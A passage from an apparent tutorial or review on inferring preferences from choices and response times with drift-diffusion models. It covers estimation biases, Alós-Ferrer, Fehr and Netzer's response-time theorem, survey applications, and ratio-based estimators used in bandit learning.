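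The error arises because the average depends on when the decision ended, which is part of what the model is supposed to explain. In the example, a drift of 2 would carry the total exactly to the barrier in half a second. The shortcut treats every decision that ends later as a sign that the drift was 2, when it is really a sign that the drift was too weak to reach the barrier by then. Decisions that end earlier suggest an even larger drift, so the estimate always ends up above 2, even if the true drift is zero.

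In the full attention model, the shortcut exaggerated the effect of gaze. The size of the error also depended on factors such as caution and the range of the options' values, so it may not cancel out when researchers compare groups. In one simulation, the first group discounted the option they were not looking at slightly more than the second group, and also saw options that varied more in value. In 69 of 200 repetitions, a test based on the shortcut wrongly indicated that the second group discounted more, while the same test with the correct likelihood never made this error.

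Liu and colleagues list eleven studies that used the shortcut or something similar, including work by Sepulveda and colleagues (2020) on gaze and goals, by Yang and Krajbich (2023) on options with several attributes, and by Lupkin and McGinty (2023) on monkeys. The problem also affects the gaze-weighted linear accumulator model, a popular tool that uses only the share of time spent looking at each option. It does not affect ordinary models with a constant drift, or the 2010 study that introduced attention-dependent drift, which used simulation to fit the model. Liu and colleagues do not claim that every conclusion from the eleven studies is wrong, but they recommend reanalysing the data where appropriate with their fast method for calculating the exact likelihood.

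### Checking a fit

Before trusting any estimate, a researcher should simulate answers from people with various known drifts, barriers and non-decision times, fit the model to those answers, and check that it recovers the true values. The simulation should use the same questions and the same number of answers as the real study, because a method that works with 500 answers may fail with 40. With this check, Huang and colleagues found that neither of two networks could reliably recover how much people discount the option they are not looking at, at least with the design they tried.

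Good recovery shows that the method works if the model is right. To test the model itself, a researcher can simulate answers from the fitted parameters and compare them with the real ones. It is better to compare the fastest, middle and slowest answers, separately for each choice, than to compare only the averages. EZ-diffusion, for example, uses three statistics to find three parameters, so it will reproduce those statistics even if the model is badly wrong. When Huang and colleagues applied their network to 72 people who judged whether statements were true, the predicted response times were off by 110 milliseconds on average, which is about as large as the whole effect of preference strength in the snack experiment described earlier.

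Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, in *Testing the drift-diffusion model* (2020), turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. It allows the barrier to rise or fall during a decision, so it can test the general idea of the model without assuming a particular shape of barrier. The test uses p(t), the probability that a person chooses A when she decides at time t. Rearranging the earlier formula for the odds under a barrier of changing height b(t) gives

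b(t) = ln[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] / (2v).

As before, the average position of the total at the moment of choice equals the drift multiplied by the mean decision time. Combining the two facts gives

v² = average of (2p(t) − 1) × ln[p(t) / (1 − p(t))], divided by twice the mean decision time.

(The 2019 draft of the paper leaves out the "twice" when it applies the formula to data, which makes the drift 41% too large.)

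Suppose a person chooses A 88% of the time, whether she decides quickly or slowly, and her mean decision time is 0.76 seconds. The only values that fit the formulas are a drift of 1 and a constant barrier of 1. These values also determine the entire distribution of her decision times. About 25% should take longer than a second, and only about 0.5% should take less than a tenth of a second. If she were instead equally likely to decide at each moment, however long she had already taken, her averages could be the same, but 12% of her decisions would take less than a tenth of a second. The test checks whether such differences between the predicted and observed times are too large to be chance.

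Fudenberg and colleagues tried the test on simulated data. The table shows how often it rejected the model at the 5% level, depending on how freely they let the barrier vary.

| Source of the simulated answers | Constant barrier only | Steady change allowed | Two changes of slope allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion, constant barrier | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| Drift-diffusion, falling barrier | 100% | 14% | 9% |
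| Decisions at random times | 100% | 98% | 28% |

A good test would reject the model 5% of the time in the first two rows and always in the last. If the test assumes a constant barrier, it rejects a true model whose barrier falls. If it allows more complicated barriers, it misses most cases in which the model is false. With only 250 answers and two changes of slope in the barrier, it rejected a true model 17% of the time.

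The paper describes the test but does not apply it to any real people, so it does not show whether the model passes. The test also does not work when a person is indifferent between the options, because her choices then contain no information about the barrier. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that if non-decision time varies randomly, it cannot be separated from the barrier without further assumptions.

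If drift equals the difference in utility, the barrier should be the same for every pair of options, and the drifts should add up. For example, someone with a drift of 0.5 for apple over pear and 2.5 for pear over turnip should have a drift of 3 for apple over turnip. Researchers can check this informally by estimating the three drifts separately, but the statistical test covers only one pair at a time.

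### How many answers each method needs

The numbers below are rough guides for one person, based on simulations and rules of thumb. Real data will usually require more, because people get distracted and their level of caution changes.

| Method | Answers needed | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| EZ-diffusion | 50 for a rough estimate, 250 for a good one, all with the same drift | Repeated questions and a quick calculation |
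| Maximum likelihood, basic model | Tens to hundreds | Drifts that differ in a known way |
| Full model with seven parameters | About 200 per condition, more if errors are rare | Long laboratory experiments |
| Hierarchical fitting | Fewer per person, if there are many people | Comparing groups |
| Simulation-trained network | 100 to 1,000 in the 2026 tests | Many datasets, or models without a simple density |
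| Formal test of the model | 250 to 1,000 to a single question | Checking the model itself |

If a person answers each question only once, EZ-diffusion cannot be fitted to individual questions, because it uses the variance of response times, which cannot be estimated from a single one. The formal test cannot be used either, because it requires an estimate of how often the person would choose A at each decision time. Pooling the questions does not help much unless their drifts are similar.

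Maximum likelihood also fails if every question has its own unrelated drift. For any barrier, each question's drift can be chosen to match its answer, and doubling both the barrier and the drifts improves the fit. With each doubling the noise matters less, and in the limit preference strength alone accounts for every response time. The best-fitting barrier is therefore infinite, much as the best-fitting utility gap is infinite when the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to a single choice.

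Even if the researcher knew the barrier and non-decision time, each drift would be estimated from one noisy decision. With a barrier of 1, choosing A after 0.3 seconds would give a drift of 3.3 and choosing it after 1.5 seconds would give 0.67, yet the same person could easily produce both times on the same question. The researcher can avoid this by using a model with fewer unknown utilities than answers, so that each utility affects many comparisons. *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, by Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, proposes an estimator that does this.

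## What response times can show without assuming a drift-diffusion model

All the estimates in the previous section depend on the drift-diffusion model being at least roughly right. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer asked what a researcher could learn without that model, and without the Bradley–Terry model's assumption about noise in choices. They assumed little more than that a person answers faster when one option seems much better to her at that moment. This assumption can be enough to show which option she prefers, but it is too weak to measure how strongly she prefers it.

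### Why the more frequent choice may have the lower utility

Suppose a woman's tastes vary from day to day. On six days in ten, she would enjoy an apple more than a pear by 1 unit of utility. On the other four, she would enjoy the pear more by 3 units. She chooses the apple 60% of the time, but the pear is worth more to her on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units. If she could have only one of the two fruits for a year, pears would be the better choice.

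Even a larger majority would not show which option has the higher average utility. She might choose the apple 99% of the time by a margin of 1 unit and the pear 1% of the time by a margin of 200, in which case the pear's average is higher. *Time Will Tell* shows that, in general, if the noise may have any distribution, we can learn nothing from choice frequencies about which option has the higher average utility. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by assuming that the noise is symmetric, so that the utility difference is as likely to be 2 units above its average as 2 units below.

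Symmetry is not always plausible. In an example from the paper, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of winning 20, and her appetite for risk varies. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, even though the gamble is worth 0.05 units more to her on average. This is because the gamble is worth 2.31 units more than the sure payment on her most adventurous days but only 0.83 units less on her most cautious days.

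### A condition on response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer assume that the utility difference on each occasion determines both the choice and the response time. Its sign decides which option the person chooses, and a larger difference in either direction makes her choose faster. The researcher doesn't need to know how much faster, but the relationship between utility difference and response time must be the same whichever option she chooses. In the drift-diffusion model, by contrast, the utility difference stays fixed and noise enters while the person is deciding.

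Under this assumption, the woman in the first example would choose the pear quickly and the apple slowly, which would warn a researcher not to trust the 60% majority. The main theorem makes this precise. Suppose that, however long we wait after the question appears, at least as many trials have already ended in a choice of the apple as in a choice of the pear. Then the apple's average utility is at least as high as the pear's. If the apple is also strictly ahead at some moment, its average utility is strictly higher. In symbols, the condition is

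p(apple) × F(apple, t) ≥ p(pear) × F(pear, t) for every time t,

where p is the share of trials in which she chooses that fruit, and F is the fraction of those choices that she makes by time t.

The proof starts with any time, such as two seconds, and the utility difference w at which a choice takes exactly that long. She chooses the apple within two seconds when it is better by at least w, and the pear within two seconds when it is better by at least w. So if the apple leads at two seconds, it is better by at least w more often than the pear is. If the apple leads at every time, the same is true for every size of advantage. Adding up over all sizes gives the average utility difference, which must then favour the apple. The researcher never needs to know which w goes with which time.

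The table shows two people who each answer the question 100 times and choose the apple 60 times.

| Time since the question appeared | First person: apple | First person: pear | Second person: apple | Second person: pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 seconds | 52 | 31 | 42 | 37 |
| No limit | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

For the first person the apple is always ahead (assuming it also leads between the times in the table), so she prefers the apple. For the second person the pear leads at first, so the condition fails and her answers don't show which she prefers. If her answers in the first second, the second second, the third second and later come from utility differences of 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, the apple is better by 0.11 on average. If the differences are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the pear is better by 0.76 on average. Both sets of differences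 satisfy the assumption.

The condition can never favour the option that a person chooses less often, because that option is behind once all her answers are counted. If she chooses one option more often, the condition can only confirm that she prefers it or leave the question undecided. But if she chooses each fruit half the time and is consistently quicker to choose the apple, the theorem implies that she prefers the apple.

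Only the ranking of response times from fastest to slowest matters, so a researcher can skip some of the cleaning that other methods require, such as subtracting a constant non-decision time or taking logarithms. *Time Will Tell* proves that, with unlimited data, the condition always holds for the preferred option if the answers come from the drift-diffusion model with constant or falling barriers. The same is true for any model with symmetric noise in which larger differences produce faster answers. A clear failure of the condition is therefore evidence against all of these models.

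### Options a person has never compared

If the noise is symmetric, a person prefers whichever of two options she chooses more often, so a researcher can identify her preference without response times. But the times can help rank two options that she has compared only with a third, as in the lottery experiments described earlier. Suppose she chooses an apple over a turnip 80% of the time and a pear over a turnip 70% of the time. These percentages do not show that she prefers the apple to the pear, because one comparison may be noisier than the other.

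The solution is to find the time by which half of all the apple–turnip trials have ended in a choice of the apple. With symmetric noise, the apple's advantage is above its average in exactly half of the trials, and she chooses the apple fastest in those trials. So this is how long she takes to choose the apple when its advantage equals its average. If the time is 1.1 seconds for the apple and 1.6 seconds for the pear, each against the turnip, the apple has the larger average advantage, so she prefers it to the pear. Comparing her mean response times could give the wrong answer, because the mean leaves out how often she chose each fruit.

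A stronger assumption is that the noise has the same distribution in every comparison. Economists call such noise Fechnerian, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner, and the Bradley–Terry model is one example. Choices alone can then rank the apple above the pear, and response times can be used to predict how often she would choose the apple over the pear. The apple–turnip trials in which she chose the apple within 1.6 seconds are those in which she preferred the apple to the turnip by more than she prefers the pear to the turnip on average. If these make up 65% of all apple–turnip trials, she should choose the apple over the pear 65% of the time. In the lottery experiments, these predictions were less accurate than those of the best standard method.

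Federico Echenique and Kota Saito had studied a simpler case in 2017, in which a person's choices and response times never vary. They worked out which sets of choices and times are consistent with a utility function and a rule that larger differences in utility produce faster answers. For example, if someone prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a turnip, the utility gap between apple and turnip is the sum of the other two gaps, so she must choose fastest between those two. If she doesn't, no utility function can explain both her choices and her times under that rule. Real response times vary too much for a researcher to apply such conditions directly.

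### The test on snack choices

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer tested their methods on data from Clithero's experiments, in which 31 people chose between 17 snacks. Benkert, Liu and Netzer summarise and extend the results in *Time is Knowledge* (2024). With no assumption about the shape of the noise, just over 60% of the choices that varied between repetitions revealed a preference. Under the standard models, this figure would approach 100% with unlimited data, so either there were too few answers or those models fail.

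In the second test, they assumed symmetric noise and predicted choices from each person's comparisons with one reference snack. About 80% of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74% for a logit model. But many of these predictions did not need response times. If someone chose crisps over the reference and the reference over chocolate, she presumably prefers crisps to chocolate. For pairs that could be predicted only from response times, about 65% of the predictions were correct, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

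When Benkert and colleagues kept only those of these pairs with a large gap between the two times, accuracy rose towards 100%. They suggest that the relationship between utility and speed varies from pair to pair, so small gaps are unreliable. Sampling error could produce the same pattern, because chance can easily reverse a small gap. Either explanation is a reason to rank preferences only when the gap is large enough. If a person might be up to 20% slower on the pear–turnip question at the same preference strength, her 1.6 seconds could be equivalent to 1.33, which is still longer than the 1.1 seconds for the apple question. If she might be up to 50% slower, it could be equivalent to 1.07, which is shorter than 1.1, so the ranking could be wrong.

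A related method addresses circular choices, in which someone usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Such choices could come from noise or from preferences that really are circular. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* uses choice frequencies and response times to tell the two apart, and concludes from two datasets that a substantial proportion of these cycles reflect circular preferences.

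### Happiness and political opinions

In most surveys, each person answers a question only once. The theorem still applies if variation between people replaces variation between occasions, but it then concerns the group's average utility. That average is meaningful only if one unit of utility means the same for everyone.

Happiness surveys have the same problem as choices. The share of people who call themselves "rather happy" does not show how happy they are, so comparing the average happiness of two groups requires assumptions about its distribution. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used response times to test these assumptions and found support for them on some questions but not others. They also checked in an online survey whether people with stronger feelings answer faster. People who called themselves "very happy" or "very unhappy" in a follow-up question had answered the first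 question faster, but this difference accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in response times, according to the paper's appendix.

Benkert and colleagues used answers from 3,743 people in the same survey to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. The share who were "rather happy" rose more slowly at higher incomes, but this could be because people who already answer yes to a yes-or-no question can't report being any happier. After taking response times into account, the researchers could reject the idea that extra income adds more and more happiness, but not the idea that it adds less and less. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, criticise Liu and Netzer's tests because such tests can only provide evidence against a hypothesis that is assumed to be true, and can never establish it.

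Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's own test starts from the opposite assumption. For each group, they plot the share of people who have answered yes by each moment minus the share who have answered no. If this lead is always above zero, the group favours yes on average. If one group's lead is always above another's, the first group favours yes more strongly, provided that utility affects speed in the same way in both. Because every lead starts at zero, they ignore answers under one second and then the fastest 5% of the rest.

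They first tried the method on questions with known answers, asking 1,102 people in the UK which of two lines was longer. The share of correct answers rose from 49% when the lengths differed by 2% to 97% when they differed by 10%. The method identified the longer line in every pair they report except the hardest. It was worse at comparing one pair with another. It did not detect a significant difference between the 8% and 10% pairs, although 84% of people were right about the first and 97% about the second, a gap far too large to be chance. The method requires one lead to stay above the other at every moment. This makes false alarms rare, but it also means the method can miss differences that are obvious from the answers alone.

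In a second survey, 1,202 people answered 22 questions about social and economic policy, and their answers were compared between groups such as men and women or richer and poorer people. On 13 questions, the method gave the same result as an ordinary comparison of percentages about whether the groups differed. On two, it found a difference that the percentages did not show. In one of these, 33% of richer people and 29% of poorer people supported a policy that would raise their own income by £2,500 but lower the national average by £5,000. This gap was significant only when response times were included (p = 0.024). With 22 questions, one or two such results could be due to chance.

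On the other seven questions, the percentages differed significantly but the new method did not confirm the difference. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that some people gave the socially acceptable answer instead of their own. They also acknowledge that the groups may really differ but the condition is too strict to detect it. On gender quotas, which 36% of women and 25% of men supported, the difference would have been significant under the new method if the fastest 12% of answers had been excluded instead of the fastest 5%.

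Benkert and colleagues had a better benchmark when they used response times to correct for the effect of a default. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. When the default was to have no appointment, 34.2% declined, and when the default was to have one, 30.3% did. In a third group, which had no default, 33.5% declined, and this was the benchmark. The method assumes that both defaults influence people equally strongly, so that someone who is indifferent would take the same time to accept either. Using this assumption and the response times, Benkert and colleagues estimated that 33.8% would decline without a default, which was closer to the benchmark than 32.3%, the simple average of the two default groups. But with about 200 people per group, each of these percentages could easily be off by three points, so the close match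 was partly luck. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the two default groups, response times gave the best of three estimates in 55% of the samples.

### When something else makes one answer faster

The theorem can fail when anything other than preference strength makes one answer faster than the other. Suppose the woman with varying tastes takes 1.3 seconds to choose the apple, when the fruits differ by 1 unit, and 1 second to choose the pear, when they differ by 3. Her pear choices are faster, so the condition fails and the researcher rightly draws no conclusion from her 60% majority for the apple. Now suppose she chooses apples out of habit, and this makes those choices 0.36 seconds faster, about as much as the habits that Lopez-Persem and colleagues measured. Her apple choices then take 0.94 seconds, less than her pear choices. The condition holds at every moment, and the researcher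 wrongly concludes that she prefers apples.

*Time Will Tell* proves that random delays are harmless if they affect both answers equally and the noise in utility is symmetric. If the noise is asymmetric, the delays can hide fast minority choices that the researcher should have treated as a warning. In the extreme case, response times have nothing to do with preferences, both answers are equally fast, and the condition holds for whichever option people choose more often. The times then seem to confirm the majority choice although they contain no information about it. This is a serious concern for surveys like Liu and Netzer's, where strength of feeling explained little of the variation in response times. Before relying on the theorem, a researcher should therefore check whether, and how strongly, response times depend on preference strength in the survey being analyzed.

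In a survey, the people who give one answer may also be faster in general. If young people favour a policy and answer quickly, the policy will lead among the earliest answers even if nobody feels strongly about it. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani did not adjust for this, to keep their demonstration simple, but advise other researchers to do so. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each person's response time by their time on a simple question, such as one about their background. This corrects for general speed but not for a tendency to give one answer faster than another.

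That tendency is most likely on sensitive questions, where Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani hope to detect misreporting. Someone may hesitate before admitting to an unpopular view that she holds strongly, which would make the view look weak. Someone else may give the acceptable answer by reflex, and that insincere answer would look like a firm conviction.

With Benkert and colleagues' framework, a researcher can repeat the analysis under several assumptions about how the two answers differ in speed, and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. In the fruit example, adding 0.36 seconds to the response time of every apple choice would put the pear choices first again and remove the false conclusion. But to choose a suitable range of corrections, the researcher needs independent evidence of how large the difference in speed could be.

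## Estimating one utility function from many different comparisons

To measure how strongly a person prefers an option, and not only which one she prefers, a researcher has to assume something like the drift-diffusion model. If all of the person's choices depend on the same utility function, the researcher can then combine her answers to many different questions, even if she answered each one only once or twice.

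### From choices and times to a straight line

In the drift-diffusion model, the mean choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) is tanh(av), and the mean decision time is a × tanh(av)/v. Dividing one by the other removes the curve from both:

v / a = mean choice / mean decision time.

If a = 1 and v = 3, for example, the mean choice is 0.995 and the mean decision time is 0.332 seconds, so their ratio is 3. The mean choice can never exceed 1, but the ratio keeps growing in proportion to preference strength.

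In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li and colleagues apply this identity to linear utility functions, in which an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a person chooses between a smaller payment now and $10 later, and her utility depends only on the dollars she receives and the days she waits. She has answered two such questions many times. A choice of +1 means she chose to wait.

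| Question | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 now or $10 in 20 days | 0.96 | 0.48 s | 2 |
| $8 now or $10 in 40 days | −0.76 | 0.76 s | −1 |

Waiting brings her $6 more in the first question and $2 more in the second. If each dollar adds w to the ratio and each day subtracts d, then 6w − 20d = 2 and 2w − 40d = −1, which gives w = 0.5 and d = 0.05. These weights also predict her answers to new questions. If she is offered $5 now or $10 in 30 days, the ratio should be 5 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.05 = 1, so with a barrier of 1 she would choose to wait 88% of the time.

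Real averages are noisy, so a researcher would ask more questions than there are weights and use ordinary linear regression to find the weights that fit best. Li and colleagues give more influence to questions that were answered more times. A computer can solve the regression in one step, whereas Li and colleagues consider the usual maximum-likelihood and Bayesian methods too slow for a program that must respond to a person in real time.

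Wang and Zaman had already used choices and times to learn preferences in 2016. Li and colleagues were the first to use response times in bandit learning, in which a program uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. (The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to learn which pays best while spending as little as possible.)

The regression estimates v/a, so caution still affects the result. The quick person from earlier has v = 1 and a = 1, and the cautious person has v = 0.5 and a = 2. Their preferences look equally strong from their choices alone, while their ratios, 1 and 0.25, make the difference look fourfold. The true difference is twofold. Choices measure av and the ratio measures v/a, so multiplying the two and taking the square root gives v. The estimator of Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues builds on this idea,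 but it uses the log-odds of each choice, which are infinite when all the answers to a question agree.

If a person's barrier stays the same across comparisons, v/a is usually enough, because dividing all her utilities by the same number does not change which option is her favourite.

### Using one answer to each question

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the regression requires repeated answers to identical questions. With a single answer, the ratio becomes c/t, which is too large on average because very fast decisions produce very large ratios. A decision that takes 0.1 seconds, for example, gives a ratio of 10. Averaging more single-answer ratios does not remove this error. For a person with a barrier of 1, they average 1.7 when the drift is 1 and 4.0 when it is 3.

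Echenique and colleagues avoid this problem with a different penalty for each answer. If g is the value of v/a that a utility function predicts for a question, the penalty is

t g²/2 − c g.

The researcher looks for the utility function with the lowest total penalty. If all the answers were to the same question, the best g would be the sum of the choices divided by the sum of the decision times, which is the ratio identity again. When the questions differ, the utility function links their values of g, so the researcher doesn't have to ask any question twice. With linear utility, the calculation still takes only one step.

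This penalty comes directly from the drift-diffusion likelihood. In the first-passage density given earlier, the drift appears only in the factor e^(cav − v²t/2). The log-likelihood of the drift is therefore

a c v − v²t/2 + a constant.

Replacing v with ag turns this into −a² × (t g²/2 − c g), plus the constant. So when the barrier is known, minimising the penalty is the same as maximising the likelihood. With linear utility, the researcher can estimate v/a without knowing the barrier, because changing a only rescales the penalty.

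The log-likelihood also equals −(t/2) × (v − ac/t)², plus a constant, so each answer acts as a measurement of the drift with value ac/t and error variance 1/t. With a = 1, choosing A after half a second counts as a measurement of 2 with a variance of 2, and choosing A after two seconds counts as a measurement of 0.5 with a variance of 0.5. A fast answer suggests a strong preference but measures it imprecisely, so it gets less weight. The simple average of c/t goes wrong because it weights fast and slow answers equally.

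The penalty also works in some cases where the basic model is wrong. If a person's starting point varies at random around zero, the likelihood becomes too complicated to use, but Echenique and colleagues prove that the ratio is still v/a. The starting points average to zero, so the total still moves, on average, by v times the mean decision time.

A constant lean towards one option does not average out. The person described earlier who was indifferent between jazz and rock but started at +0.3 towards jazz has a mean choice of 0.3 and a mean decision time of 0.91. Her ratio is 0.33, which looks like a mild preference for jazz. A falling barrier also distorts the ratio, because slow decisions end at a lower barrier than fast ones. This makes weak preferences look stronger relative to strong ones.

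A researcher who wants to predict response times as well as choices must also estimate the barrier. Echenique and colleagues pick the barrier that best predicts the person's average response time. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* instead uses a formula that gives most weight to the fastest answers, because their speed depends much more on the barrier than on the drift. Accidental clicks would probably distort this estimate badly.

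All these calculations assume that one utility function produced every answer, and pooling people with different preferences biases the ratio. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the same ratio to build another loss that also suits neural reward models.

### How much information response times add

Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate a quantity. With many answers, the variance of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the total information. Each answer's information is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. If a researcher uses response times, the curvature for the drift is the decision time t, so the average information per answer is the mean decision time. If she ignores response times, the average information is a² × (1 − tanh²(av)), which is a² times the variance of the choice. The table compares the two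 for a barrier of 1.

| Preference strength (v) | Information from choice and time | Information from choice alone | Share that choices keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 3% |

Response times add almost no information when the options are almost equally preferred, but they provide nearly all of it when the preference is strong. With 30 answers and a drift of 3, the standard error of the estimated drift would be about 0.32 with response times and 1.8 without them. Even 1.8 understates the uncertainty, because there is a 93% chance that all 30 answers would agree, and the best estimate from choices alone would then be infinite.

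The share that choices keep depends only on the product of a and v. For a cautious person with a barrier of 2, it falls to 15% at a drift of 1. Cautious people make highly consistent choices even when their preferences are only moderately strong, so response times are most useful for them.

Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for their regression. Their bound uses the mean decision time of the quickest question for every question in a dataset, so it cannot show whether response times help with close questions. In their simulations, response times added little when preferences were weak but did no harm.

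The table assumes that the model is right and that the researcher knows each decision time exactly.

### Leaving in the non-decision time

Suppose a person with a barrier of 1 spends 0.5 seconds reading and clicking, and the researcher forgets to subtract this time before calculating the ratio. For a drift of 1, the ratio is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.5), or about 0.60. For a drift of 3, it is 0.995 / (0.33 + 0.5), or about 1.20. The estimate only doubles when the preference is three times as strong. The ratio cannot exceed 1/0.5 = 2, however strong the preference, so the estimates still saturate.

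The researcher may still find the person's favourite option. The distorted ratio always rises with the true drift, so the options stay in the right order if she compares them all with the same reference. When Li and colleagues left the non-decision time in, their program found the best option about as often as before. In one of their three tests, each snack had its own utility and was compared only with a reference snack, so the distortion could not have changed the order. Each simulated person's non-decision time was also constant in all three tests.

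The order of two options can change when a researcher adds up the values of several features. Suppose a buyer values one laptop's better screen at 3 units, and another laptop's lower weight and quieter fan at 1.2 units each. She should prefer the laptop with the better screen, by 3 to 2.4. If the researcher measured each feature separately and left half a second of non-decision time in the response times, the estimates are 1.20 for the screen and 0.70 for each of the other two features. The second laptop then appears better, by 1.40 to 1.20.

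Subtracting too much non-decision time from the response times can be worse than subtracting too little. With a barrier of 1 and a drift of 3, leaving in an extra 0.2 seconds gives a drift estimate of 1.9, while removing 0.2 seconds too many gives 7.6. Removing too much would also give the fastest answers negative decision times. When the non-decision time is uncertain, a low estimate is therefore safer, especially if the aim is only to rank the options.

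### A test on choices between sooner and later payments

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on data from an experiment that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. Each of 100 people made about 141 choices between an amount of money now and $10 after a delay. For each person, Echenique's team used the first 100 choices to estimate one weight for money and one for delay, then predicted the remaining 40 or so.

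| Model | Wrong predictions | Average errors in 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion, choices and times | 6.3% | 2.5 |
| Drift-diffusion, choices only | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| Race model | 12.2% | 4.9 |

Using response times removed about one error in six, a real but modest improvement of half a choice per person. The choice-only model already had 100 choices from which to estimate two weights, so response times could add little. Some errors are also unavoidable because people are inconsistent.

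The researchers also checked whether the model predicted response times. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the drift-diffusion model were exactly right, only about 80% should, so the real times seem to have varied less than the model predicted. This is possibly because the analysis treated the whole response time as decision time, although people presumably spent some of it reading and clicking, which may vary less than decision time.

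The fit with response times also implied that almost 90% of participants were more patient, discounting future money less, than the fit without them did. Echenique and colleagues consider the fit with response times more credible because it predicted choices better. But it predicted them only slightly better, and the method could have distorted the weights if it treated reading time as hesitation.

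### Utility functions without a fixed formula

A linear utility function is often too simple. Someone may like lemonade best with a moderate amount of sugar, so her utility rises and then falls as the sugar increases. A researcher can add the square of the sugar content as another feature, but this requires guessing the shape of the curve in advance.

Gaussian-process models assume only that similar options tend to have similar utilities. If a person likes lemonade with 8 and 10 grams of sugar, the model predicts that she will like it with 9 grams too. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is greater for drinks unlike any she has tried.

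In *Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences*, Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues (2024) propose two ways to include response times in Gaussian-process models. One stacks several Gaussian processes, and the other uses an approximate drift-diffusion likelihood. On three real datasets covering perception and preferences, their models estimated the underlying values and predicted new choices better than the comparison models.

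An earlier version of the work, *Response Time Improves Choice Prediction and Function Estimation for Gaussian Process Models* (Shvartsman, Letham and Keeley, 2023), explains why an approximation is necessary. Fitting a flexible model usually requires calculating how the likelihood changes with each parameter, which is hard for the drift-diffusion likelihood. Shvartsman and colleagues replace this likelihood with standard skewed distributions, each with three parameters.

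If the researcher already knew the barrier and the non-decision time, she could use the exact likelihood. Each answer would then act as a measurement of the drift with a normally distributed error, which is the easiest case for a Gaussian process. Suppose that the barrier is 1 and that, before a question, the model's estimate of the drift is 0 with a variance of 1. If the person chooses A after half a second, the estimate rises to 0.67. If the person chooses A after two seconds, it rises only to 0.33, but the remaining variance is half as large as after the faster answer.

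The flexibility of a Gaussian process is a disadvantage when data are scarce. A linear function of money and delay has two weights, and every answer helps to estimate them. In a Gaussian process, an answer about one drink provides little information about a very different drink. A linear model is therefore a sensible starting point when a person has answered only a few dozen questions.

### Choosing questions under a time budget

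A program that learns someone's preferences can often choose its questions, but the person has limited time. A question about two options the person likes almost equally gives the most information about its own drift, but also takes the longest to answer. The next table shows the information in an answer divided by the average response time, with a barrier of 1 and half a second of non-decision time.

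| Preference strength (v) | Mean response time | Information per second, choices only | Information per second, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 s | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 s | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.26 s | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.98 s | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.83 s | 0.01 | 0.40 |

For a method that uses only choices, a close question is worth the extra time, because it takes less than twice as long as a question with a drift of 3 but gives over 50 times as much information per second. If the method also uses response times, the close question gives less than twice as much information per second. Without non-decision time, this advantage would disappear, because every second of deliberation would be equally informative.

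The best question also depends on which quantity the program is estimating. Suppose each extra chocolate in a box adds 1 to a person's drift, and the program has to estimate that value. It can offer boxes that differ by one chocolate or by three. With a difference of three, it divides the measured drift by three, which also divides any error by three. An answer about three chocolates is therefore nearly four times as informative as an answer about one when the program uses both choices and response times. If it uses only choices, the answer about three is about a fifth as informative as the answer about one, because the person almost always takes the bigger box.

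A choice-only method would ideally offer options that differ greatly in their features but are almost equal in value to the person, such as a large payment after a long wait and a small one now. But finding such pairs requires a rough estimate of how the person weighs money against delay, which is what the method is meant to measure.

### Finding a favourite by elimination

Li and colleagues consider a program that has to find a person's favourite option before a fixed amount of her time runs out. They use an existing method called Generalized Successive Elimination, which works as follows:

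1. Divide the total time equally between several phases, and hold back a few seconds in each in case the last answer is slow.
2. Work out how often to ask each question in the current phase, so as to minimise the largest uncertainty about the difference in utility between any two remaining options.
3. Draw questions at random in those proportions until the time for the phase runs out.
4. Estimate the utility function from the answers in that phase.
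5. Keep the options with the highest estimated utilities, discard the rest and start the next phase. Stop when one option remains.

For example, if the program starts with 17 snacks and keeps about one in six after each phase, three remain after the first phase and one after the second. If it has 100 seconds in total and holds back 10 in each phase, it can spend 40 seconds per phase on questions.

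This procedure uses response times in its fourth step. Li and colleagues compared their regression on choices and times with ordinary logistic regression on choices alone. They also tried a choice-only version that favoured close questions, which they predicted from the previous phase's estimates.

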